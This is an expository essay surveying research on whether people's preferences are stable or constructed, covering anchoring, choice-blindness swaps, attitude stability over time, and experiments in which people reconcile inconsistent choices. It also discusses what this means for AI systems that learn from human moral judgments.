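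If a company asks every user the same question first, it can collect perfectly consistent answers without learning whether a different first question would have changed them.

### The case for preferences that come before the question

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had overstated the role of construction. He believes that people also have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never encountered. A person may be disposed to enjoy a certain kind of pillow before anyone has made one. Sleeping on it would then reveal her preference rather than create it.

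Simonson also objects to how experimenters choose their examples. To demonstrate an effect of context, they tend to use closely matched options, and they compare randomly assigned groups, so differences between people's tastes average out. These experiments are good at detecting the influence of the question but poorly suited to showing how much a person's own tastes matter. If half the people in a study love heavy mugs and half hate them, the average can hide those strong preferences while still revealing a small effect of wording.

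Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and Payne replied in the same year that people can construct preferences from remembered experiences, feelings and general values, rather than from nothing. They also consider it difficult to identify an inherent preference independently of the choices it is supposed to explain. They think researchers should study when and why preferences are stable. A person who constructs her preference each time she is asked may still give the same answer if her materials and surroundings stay the same.

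If the reply is right, stability is weaker evidence that preferences are inherent. But a defender of stable targets can accept this and still keep much of their case, because a target can be stable whatever its origin. The origin of a preference matters mainly when someone can change the surroundings.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position, suggesting that people construct preferences when they enter a new category and develop more stable ones with experience. In their example of expectant parents, a father buying his first pushchair doesn't know whether to prefer a heavy one for stability or a light one for handling, while a mother who has already owned a heavy one is certain she wants a light one and hardly looks at the others.

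An experiment tested which part of experience matters by giving 84 students different introductions to unpleasant sounds. The sounds varied in loudness, length and how many points they earned. Some students only read descriptions, while others also heard the sounds. Two further groups chose between pairs before listening. One group had easy choices, in which one sound was as loud and long as the other but earned fewer points. The other group had harder choices, such as whether extra points were worth a louder sound. All the students then compared ten new sounds in every possible pair.

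Preferences stabilised fastest among those who had faced hard trade-offs. In later studies, making a choice and repeating it also increased stability. These results fit two explanations equally well. Simonson could say that the hard choices helped people find out what they had always preferred, but the choices may also have set a precedent, so that a student who once accepted more noise for more points continued to do so. Students who started with short sounds and those who started with long ones still disagreed after three questions, as precedent predicts, but three questions are far too few to represent years of buying wine or raising children.

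### When does the question matter most?

In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff arranged the possible views of people's values on a spectrum. At one end, people have articulated values, which give them a definite answer to every question a researcher might ask. At the other, they have only a few basic values, such as fairness or their family's health, and must derive answers to more specific questions. In between, they have partial perspectives, which are stable views on some aspects of an issue that they still have to combine into an answer.

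Deriving an answer from basic values differs from making one up because the values rule out some answers. They may still leave a range of answers open, as in the partial hypothesis.

Fischhoff thinks people's position on the spectrum depends on the question. They are more likely to have articulated values about matters that are familiar, that have affected them personally and whose consequences are few and similar to one another. An interviewer who assumes articulated values when people have only basic ones may record the effect of his question as an opinion. He may also disturb a settled view if he talks people through the arguments when they have already made up their minds.

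Construction should therefore be strongest when options are unfamiliar and trade-offs are hard, as they are for the father in the pushchair shop. Features that are hard to judge in isolation add to the problem. In a study by Hsee and colleagues that Ariely and colleagues cite, one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person saw only one candidate, the first got more favourable judgements. People who saw both preferred the second, presumably because the comparison showed them that 1,000 jobs wasn't very many.

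Construction should be weakest with familiar goods and where one option is clearly superior. The evidence on clear superiority is good, since nearly all the business students valued the better wine above the ordinary one, whatever their digits. The evidence on familiarity is more mixed, because dice didn't affect the price of wine in one study but anchors did affect the prices of chocolates and keyboards in others. Knowing a product well may also differ from knowing how to price it. Someone who has drunk coffee from the same mug for ten years can be sure she wants to keep it but have no idea what she would sell it for.

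## Do people recognise and keep to their own earlier judgments?

We can also test for a settled judgment without changing the question. Someone with a settled judgment should recognise her answer when shown it a minute later, and give much the same answer the following week. Psychologists have tested recognition by secretly swapping people's answers for the opposite ones.

### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

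Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

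Participants pointed out the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even when the faces were dissimilar and viewing time was unlimited, they pointed it out in no more than 27% of trials. In the other trials, participants generally explained why they had chosen the face in their hand, with as much detail and confidence as when there had been no swap. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so that choice still had some influence on their answers. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

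People also miss swaps of products they can taste or smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions because few people care much about jam or strangers' faces. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half the participants read general principles, and the others read statements about current issues such as government surveillance of email. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had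 strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now saw her rating next to a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the slip had reversed.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants let at least one stand. These figures leave out answers at the midpoint, where a reversal changes nothing. People were more likely to correct reversals of strong opinions, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged which view people had argued for. Counting only unanimous ratings, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

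Detection rates vary between studies of political opinions too. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered survey answers during a Swedish election campaign, and participants noticed at most 22% of the changes. In an Argentine experiment, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, participants noticed 40% of 131 altered answers. No participant who initially said which presidential candidate they would vote for had changed their mind by the end.

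### Do people notice but say nothing?

An experimenter can only count the swaps that people report. Someone who notices the wrong photograph might think she pointed at the wrong one, or keep quiet out of politeness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face experiment had shown people weren't simply afraid to speak up. In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues tried to make it easy for people to say they had misread a statement. At the end they revealed the trick, and anyone who then claimed to have felt something was wrong was counted as having noticed. They thought this would, if anything, overstate how many people had noticed.

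*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) disputes their conclusion. In its first experiment, 41 people at a computer guessed which of two photographs had received a higher rating in a contest. The program swapped their choice in eight of 30 trials, and participants reported 56% of the swaps while explaining their choices. When asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps before anyone had told them. Ten people had reported nothing during the trials, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils also widened on swaps they hadn't reported.

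After the debriefing, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet that showed every pair, with few false alarms. This figure may overstate how many swaps they noticed at the time. Someone who remembers explaining a picture of a harbour, but would choose the mountain beside it, can work out that there was a swap even if she missed it. She can only do this if she still prefers the mountain, which is some evidence for stable preferences. What participants said before the debriefing is stronger evidence that they noticed swaps. But eight swaps also give people more opportunity to become suspicious than two or three do, and only ten participants reported the first one.

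The method of counting can make a large difference, as it also did in a study of adolescents, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*:

| Study | Reported at the time | Counting later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | at most 26% |
| Moral principles (Hall and colleagues) | 34% | 44% |
| Moral issues (Hall and colleagues) | 49% | 50% |
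| Adolescents (*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*) | about 10% | 55–58% |
| Contest photographs (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*) | 56% | 92% |

*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which people also reported more swaps when cues suggested that the experimenter was incompetent. Some participants may therefore be trusting the evidence in front of them over their memory of a choice. That is usually sensible, because a form with one's own marks on it is rarely wrong. Missing a swap may show that a person doesn't remember her choice well, or doesn't trust her memory, but it doesn't prove that she had no preference.

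### Does the false answer last?

If people were only playing along when they accepted altered answers, their opinions should be the same afterwards. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 140 people at a Swedish university. Participants marked on a line from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with 12 political statements. Software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midline, and the experimenter went over four answers with them, including those two. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected 48% of the moved ones. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later, before learning about the manipulation.

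This table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midline from the person's original answer. The bottom row combines the two rows above it:

| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 11% | 12% |
| Moved, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Moved, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| All moved answers | about 42% | about 26% |

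Looking only at the accepted answers overstates the effect, because participants tended to accept changes to opinions they held with less confidence, and those opinions might have shifted anyway. The software chose at random which answers to move, so the fairest comparison is between all the moved answers and those it left alone. Most opinions survived the manipulation, but after a week 26% of the moved answers had crossed the midline, compared with 12% of the others. The average shift towards the false answer was about 13 points on the 100-point scale at first and 5 points after a week. Playing along can't easily explain a shift that lasts a week, although in the first few minutes people may have been sticking to a position they had just defended in front of someone.

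Half of the participants had to explain their answers, and the others only read them out. Among the accepted answers, those that people had explained shifted about ten points further in the first few minutes than those they had only read out. Across all the moved answers, the difference was only three points and could be due to chance. Participants decided for themselves which answers to accept, so the two groups of accepted answers may have differed from the start. If the larger difference is real, asking people for reasons may not improve their judgments, because someone who argues for a false answer may talk herself into it. Strandberg and colleagues report that a second experiment with 232 people replicated the result.

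People most often corrected opinions that were both extreme and confident. This fits the partial hypothesis.

### Do people come to like what they chose?

Genuine choices may also change what people like. In experiments that go back to Jack Brehm in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. Their rating of the chosen item tends to rise and that of the rejected one to fall. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

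Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 out of 10 for a blue mug and 5 for a green one, but her ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 6. She chooses the blue mug because she likes it more, a difference her first ratings missed. When she rates the mugs again, her most likely ratings are about 7 and 5. The gap has grown from zero to two, although she likes each mug as much as before.

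To measure this artefact, Chen and Risen had another group rate everything twice before choosing. A choice can't affect a rating that came before it, yet the items that people later chose had already pulled ahead by the second rating. One can therefore estimate the real effect by subtraction:

effect of choosing = spread in (rate, choose, rate) − spread in (rate, rate, choose)

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that controlled for the artefact and still found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Another way to avoid the artefact is to use a choice that can't reveal anyone's tastes. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations that were hidden from them, and they then gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had picked.

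Swapped choices avoid the problem in a similar way, because the person ends up with the option she turned down. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that people like the swapped-in option more within seconds. However, Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect Taya and colleagues found with faces had disappeared a week later.

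Choosing therefore probably changes preferences somewhat, at least for a while. If a company asks new users to pick a chatty or a terse assistant and surveys them soon afterwards, some of their satisfaction may come from having picked the assistant themselves.

### Asking the same question again

People also change their answers when nobody interferes. In the Swedish experiment, 12% of the answers that the software had not altered were on the other side of the midline a week later.

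How stable people's answers are can depend on how they are asked. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of the adults after six months. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were fairly stable, but their behaviour was much less stable in tasks such as choosing between gambles or pumping up an on-screen balloon that might burst.

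Stable self-descriptions and unstable game scores are awkward for economists who trust what people do over what they say, but neither result settles whether people have a fixed attitude to risk. Someone who thinks of herself as cautious can say so every year, whatever she does with her money. An unstable score in a balloon game could mean that she has no steady attitude to risk, or that a short game measures it badly.

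In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that had put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed their answers, but on some issues the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answers should have been worse predictors. Converse concluded that on such issues some people held a firm opinion, and that the others had no real opinion (a "non-attitude") and answered almost at random.

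To see why the timing matters, suppose that 85% of people give the same yes-or-no answer after two years. Three different explanations fit this figure:

| Explanation | Same answer after 2 years | Same answer after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 15% chance of changing their mind every two years | 85% | 74.5% |
| 70% have a firm view and 30% toss a coin each time | 85% | 85% |
| Everyone has a firm view but misreports it about 8% of the time | 85% | 85% |

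Converse's evidence counts against the first explanation. In 1975, Christopher Achen argued for something like the third, which would be the fixed hypothesis with random error, and blamed vague survey questions for much of the instability. Researchers can't distinguish this hypothesis from a mixture of firm views and non-attitudes by repeating a question, because both predict the same agreement after any interval.

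Hall and colleagues considered whether the opinions that people failed to recognise in the moral survey were non-attitudes. They were reluctant to accept this because it would suggest that half of the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most prominent current moral issues. The answers that participants failed to correct weren't mild either, since reversing them shifted them by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale.

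### Moral judgments for an AI to follow

An AI that learns from people's judgments has to distinguish changes in those judgments that it should follow from changes it should ignore. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examined this by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

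On average, participants went against their own more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when one patient was better in seven of the eight respects, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided. Someone who tossed a coin on all ten showings of a comparison would score about 38% on this measure, not 50%, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance. A score of 20% is roughly halfway between perfect consistency and tossing a coin.

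Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked whether the models from different sessions were similar. They then trained AI models to predict participants' choices and tested them on choices left out of the training data. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was smallest for the language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, and largest for a neural network trained separately for each person.

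Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person shown the same comparison sometimes favours the patient with children and sometimes the other patient, no single prediction can match both answers. A higher error rate doesn't show whether the AI has failed to learn her values or whether her answers don't express a consistent view.

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate change, as when someone revises her judgment after more experience and thought, from noise caused by things like tiredness or wandering attention. They hold that an AI should follow legitimate change and disregard noise. The distinction is reasonable, but it is hard to apply to their data because both could lead to the same choices. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer details about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got bored and taken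 a shortcut.

Some evidence suggests that constant noise didn't cause all of the instability. For the least stable participants, the neural network's errors increased with time since training in three of four tests, whereas constant noise would have kept the error rate the same. But people who became more careless from one session to the next could also have produced this pattern. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show why someone changed her mind.

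The study's design could reveal a little more than its combined score does, because each repeated comparison appeared twice within sessions that took about 22 minutes. Few people revise their moral views in that time, so contradictions within a session are probably mostly noise. If contradictions between sessions were more common, the difference would give a rough estimate of lasting change. It still wouldn't show whether the change was legitimate, because people can also get into the habit of using a shortcut.

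One proposal is to ask people for their reasons or point out their inconsistencies. Reasons would help if people could report them accurately, but participants in choice blindness experiments gave convincing reasons for answers they hadn't given. In the kidney study, the people with the most consistent answers tended to say they had considered more details than their choices reflected. Someone who switched to the patient with children because of tiredness might sincerely explain that children matter most to her.

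## Do the inconsistencies disappear when people reflect?

Most experiments on framing, defaults and response methods record people's first reactions. To test what people approve of after reflection, an experimenter has to let them reconsider. The most direct way is reconciliation, in which people see their own conflicting answers and may revise them.

Reconciling their answers can make people consistent without removing the effect of the frame they saw first. Suppose half of a class first reads the disease problem in terms of lives saved, and the other half in terms of deaths. Everyone then sees both versions and may revise, and each student ends up giving the same answer to both. If 70% of those who began with lives saved settle on the certain programme, but only 30% of those who began with deaths do, then for at least 40% of the students the final answer depends on which version came first.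 A stable target requires convergence as well as consistency, meaning that each person would reach the same answer whichever frame they began with. Most reconciliation experiments measure only consistency.

### Arguments for and against

Several early experiments used a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
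|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain, and D over C because the odds are similar and D's prize is much larger. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. This requirement is a form of the independence axiom, a foundation of expected utility theory. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the axiom, at first made the popular choices himself. He later reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

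Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would agree with Savage. Participants made their choices, then read one argument for following the axiom and one for violating it. Most of those who had violated it kept their choices. In a second experiment, people read the arguments first. They found the argument against the axiom more convincing but mostly followed the axiom in Allais's problem anyway, a result that Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

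The original sample had only 29 people, and their choices were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the experiment to modern standards. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse's participants also often maintained their violations after reading arguments against those choices.

An earlier study found more support for the axioms. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed five principles of decision theory with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices agreed with the principles either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the executives. A half-hour conversation with an expert is a fairly natural way to reflect, but the expert is also eliciting choices while knowing which ones agree with the theory.

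The choices that survived these arguments don't count against a stable target, though. If someone wants A and D no matter how the question is framed, her judgment is stable, even though it conflicts with expected utility theory. She may value certainty. But the experiments show that reflection doesn't reliably bring people's choices into line with the theory, so an AI can't assume that a person would, on reflection, endorse whatever makes her choices fit it.

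### Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted to follow, without presenting arguments, and then tested whether they followed them. The main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, who played for real money.

In the first stage, participants saw rules drawn with coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery. They could either let a rule make a choice for them or make that choice themselves. For example, under transitivity, a participant who chose blue over orange and orange over green would automatically receive blue in a choice between blue and green. Each of the six standard rules had a control rule that prescribed the opposite, which here would give the participant green. Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the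 time and the control rules about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked these lotteries because similar ones had produced many violations before. Endorsing a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

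In the third stage, participants saw each selected rule next to the choices that broke it, along with an explanation of the conflict. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. There were 468 violations of selected standard rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | The favourite of three options still wins when one of the others is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 21% |
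| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chances of winning large prizes, at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| Transitivity | Rankings don't run in a circle | 41 | 66% | 5% | 29% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| Branch independence | Swapping one shared part of both lotteries for another doesn't change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 45% |
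| Consistency | The same question gets the same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| All | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 41% |

Participants fixed 218 violations by changing the choice and 59 by dropping the rule. The remaining 191 fit neither description, and in about nine out of ten of these the participant changed nothing.

Nielsen and Rehbeck emphasise that 79% of revisions favoured the rule. That is 218 of the 277 cases in which people resolved the conflict simply by changing the choice or dropping the rule. The figure shows which of the two people tend to give up when they resolve a conflict. It leaves out everyone who was content to live with the contradiction or too tired to deal with it, so it doesn't measure how often reflection leads people to correct a choice. People corrected the choice in 47% of all 468 violations.

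Even the 47% may be too high. People who had selected one of the control rules changed their choices to fit it in 25 of 124 violations, or 20%. Few people can have a considered commitment to a rule like "if you prefer blue to orange, take orange", so some of these changes probably came from confusion or a wish to comply with whatever rule was on the screen. The same causes could explain some of the 218 corrections. But we can't simply subtract 20 from 47, because the few people who selected control rules may have been more easily confused than the others.

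In some of the 191 unresolved cases, however, participants may not have deliberately refused to resolve the conflict. In the laboratory version, their earlier answers stood unless they acted, so leaving a conflict alone was the default. They also left more conflicts alone at their last opportunity than at their first (40% compared with 31%), although this difference could be due to chance. In another version, where making their own choice cost participants a dollar and they selected more rules, the share rose from 33% to 65%. But when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online version that required an active answer, people still left 40% of their violations of independence unresolved.

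It is also unclear whether people who correct a choice are discovering a preference they already had. One participant said afterwards that her hardest choices were the ones that conflicted with the rule, and that she had switched them all to follow it. She may have discovered what she wanted, or she may have had no preference between the lotteries and used the rule to break a tie, in which case the rule produced the answer she then endorsed.

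### Which rules do people correct themselves to follow?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced the original calculations exactly, then changed the statistical method. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated every violation as an independent observation, although one person could have up to 22 opportunities to revise. Some rules also had more questions than others, so dominance accounted for 41% of all violations. Bayle and colleagues gave equal weight to each person who had violated a given rule and allowed for similarity between answers from the same person.

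Overall, people still corrected their choices more often to fit standard rules than to fit control rules. But when Bayle and colleagues tested each rule separately, the difference was statistically significant for only two of the six, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. With the original method, it was also significant for branch independence.

This doesn't mean that people reject the other four. Participants fixed 79% of their violations of consistency, more than for any other rule, but few had selected its control rule, so there were only seven violations to compare with. The evidence on independence is stronger. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online version, with 500 participants, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. That agrees with the experiments in which people read arguments.

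Bayle and colleagues suggest that rules about mixtures of lotteries are too complicated for people to recognise their own violations, even with the rule in front of them. If so, people who leave such a violation alone haven't rejected the rule on reflection, because they haven't understood it. But in the online results, people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about as likely to drop the independence axiom as to change their choices, while people who did badly were about twice as likely to change their choices. So the people best equipped to see the conflict were less inclined to side with the axiom than those who did badly on the test.

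Bayle and colleagues also tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives, and only that rule, in a new online experiment with 451 people. It confirmed the original pattern, but the effect was much smaller. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the rule by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the control rule. By the same measure, the original laboratory figures were 71% and 17%. In the online experiment, 51% of participants selected the control rule, which suggests that many weren't paying attention or didn't understand it.

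Herweg and colleagues modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They dropped the control rules, whose absurdity might have made the standard rules look more attractive, and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". They also let participants revise any of their choices, whether or not it conflicted with a rule. In this version, participants selected the standard rules only 61% of the time.

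Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if she ended up doing neither. Of the violations that fit either definition, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

Much of the disagreement comes from which people each study counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied corrections only among people who had already selected the rule, which leaves out those most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. Herweg and colleagues' broader definition has its own weakness, because it counts people as breaking a rule intentionally if they never selected it, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything. So neither the 79% nor the 70% is a good estimate of how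 people in general regard their inconsistencies.

### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Most of these rules concern how choices between different lotteries should fit together. Benjamin and colleagues came closer to testing description invariance by showing people the same investments in several frames. They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement. At age 35, the students could choose a safe or a risky investment, and those who chose the risky one would choose again at 50, after it had done well or badly. The payoffs were hypothetical sums to live on each year after 65.

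The students saw these plans in seven frames. One showed the whole tree of decisions, another showed the plans as lotteries that unfold in steps, and a third gave only the final odds. For example, two successive 50% chances in one frame became a single 25% chance in another. In one comparison, 25% of students chose a plan when they saw the chances in steps, and 43% chose the same plan when they saw only the final odds.

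After the students had made all their choices, a program showed them pairs of conflicting answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students who said no could keep either answer. They could also change their minds and leave both answers as they were or reverse both. Circular rankings had a separate step, in which students could put the options in order or decline to. The whole procedure ran twice per session, and 237 students returned two to four weeks later for a second session with the same format. The results for these students were:

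| | First answers | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Possible conflicts between frames that occurred | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Possible circular rankings that occurred | 38.1% | 5.3% |

When these students saw a conflict between two frames, they changed their choices to remove it 46% of the time. Repeated rounds reduced the number of conflicts further, and by the end of the second session a third of the students had none left. But one kind of conflict, choosing differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Some people may think on reflection that what they gave up should matter.

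Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed, and the students made these inconsistent only 1.9% of the time, so the opportunity to revise was not enough to make people change their answers. But when answers conflicted, the screen also showed students that they had chosen different options in the two questions, which it could not do when the answers agreed. Some students may have made their answers consistent because the contradiction was pointed out to them, although only about 1% of those who revised said they were trying to please the experimenters.

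The revisions leaned slightly towards riskier investments. In the choices for age 50, the share taking the risky option rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round. Benjamin and colleagues then fitted a model in which each person has a stable attitude to risk and makes random errors. In this model, average attitudes to risk didn't change, but the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. The model estimated that most students were tolerant of risk, so their errors had tended to make them look too cautious, and they looked bolder as the errors shrank. This model, which represents the fixed hypothesis with random error, fits the data reasonably well, but it assumes that attitudes to risk are stable and so can't test whether they are.

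When asked why they had revised their choices, 46% of the students said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the rule that the choices should agree, since deliberation may have helped the second group understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, the second answer means that the procedure changed those students' preferences. Students who kept conflicting choices mostly said the two situations were different enough to justify the conflict (57%) or that some options were equally good to them (25%).

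### From consistent answers to the same answer

Students might resolve conflicts between their answers in each session without getting closer to any underlying preference. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues compared the two sessions. If students were uncovering the same preferences each time, their final answers should agree across sessions more often than their first answers did. Agreement was 68.1% for first answers and 72.2% for final answers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the students were moving towards the same preferences.

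Conflicts between frames fell by nearly two thirds, but disagreements between sessions fell only from 31.9% to 27.8%, about an eighth. Four fifths of the students faced different sums of money in the second session, which gave some of them a reason to answer differently. But even among those who faced the same sums, disagreements fell only from 27.5% to 22.3%. Some students may also have changed their minds in the weeks between sessions.

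This comparison is between occasions rather than starting frames, so it doesn't quite test convergence as defined above. A third of the students saw the frames in one order and another third saw them in the reverse order, so comparing the final choices of these two groups would be a more direct test. An even better experiment would randomly assign each person one frame, show them only that frame for a while, and then take everyone through the same reconciliation.

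The experiment by Herweg and colleagues contains something similar for the dominance rule, because they assigned people to different displays of the same bets. In this example, the columns show what each bet pays depending on a random draw:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second bet | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both bets have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first is better. But in the last column, the first bet pays nothing and the second pays €30, so anyone who took the first would know they had missed out on €30. Among the 237 people who saw the outcomes matched up this way, 52% chose a dominated bet, like the second, at least once. Another 112 people saw the same bets with each one's prizes listed by size, and none of them did.

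The people who saw the matched outcomes could then revise their choices. Of the dominance violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, 45% were intentional, so a good number of people stood by a choice that nobody had made in the other display. This is defensible if they wanted to avoid regret, because the matched display showed them what they would miss. The two groups were then answering different questions. But if the people in the other group would also care about regret once they thought of it, they made no such choices only because their display didn't bring regret to mind. In both cases, people reflected on the considerations that their own display had raised.

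### Does experience uncover preferences?

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but must discover them through thought and experience. If this "discovered preference hypothesis" is right, people give inconsistent answers in an unfamiliar experiment because they are still working out what they prefer, and the inconsistencies should disappear with practice.

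The markets that eliminated preference reversals are good evidence for at least part of this. Repeated choice without a market also helps somewhat. Benjamin and colleagues review experiments in which people faced the same lotteries over several rounds. Their choices usually moved closer to expected utility theory, though in some experiments only when people saw how the lotteries turned out. Substantial deviations typically remained. In a study by Breig and Feldman, people made 25 risky choices twice and then got a chance to revise some of them. Their score on an index of consistency with expected utility rose from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap to the maximum of 1. That probably understates what revision can do, since people could revise only some of their choices.

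Plott's hypothesis also implies that people's valuations should converge whatever the starting price, because trading in a market is supposed to help them discover what a good is worth to them. In the noise auctions that Ariely and colleagues ran, however, the valuations of groups that started from different prices did not converge.

In 2003, the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested an alternative, the shaping hypothesis, which holds that people who are unsure what something is worth to them adjust their bids towards the prices they have seen. They found signs of this in repeated auctions, even though another bidder's price told participants nothing about their own tastes. Both hypotheses predict that people in a market become more consistent, so distinguishing the hypotheses requires comparing markets with different price histories.

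It is more plausible that people discover a preference they already had when experience reveals something about the option itself, as it does with Simonson's pillow. In a market for lotteries, people mostly learn the rules and what others will pay. Practice may also help people avoid dominated bets, but this needn't reveal any hidden taste, because almost everyone prefers more money to less.

### Does more thought or expertise help?

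Sometimes very little thought is enough to remove an inconsistency. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment on the attraction effect, in which people favour an option more when a clearly inferior version of it is also available. Participants could keep changing their choice for 20 seconds. The effect appeared in their initial choices but not in their final ones. In this case, the context effect looks like a hasty error that people correct as they reach a preference that doesn't depend on the extra option.

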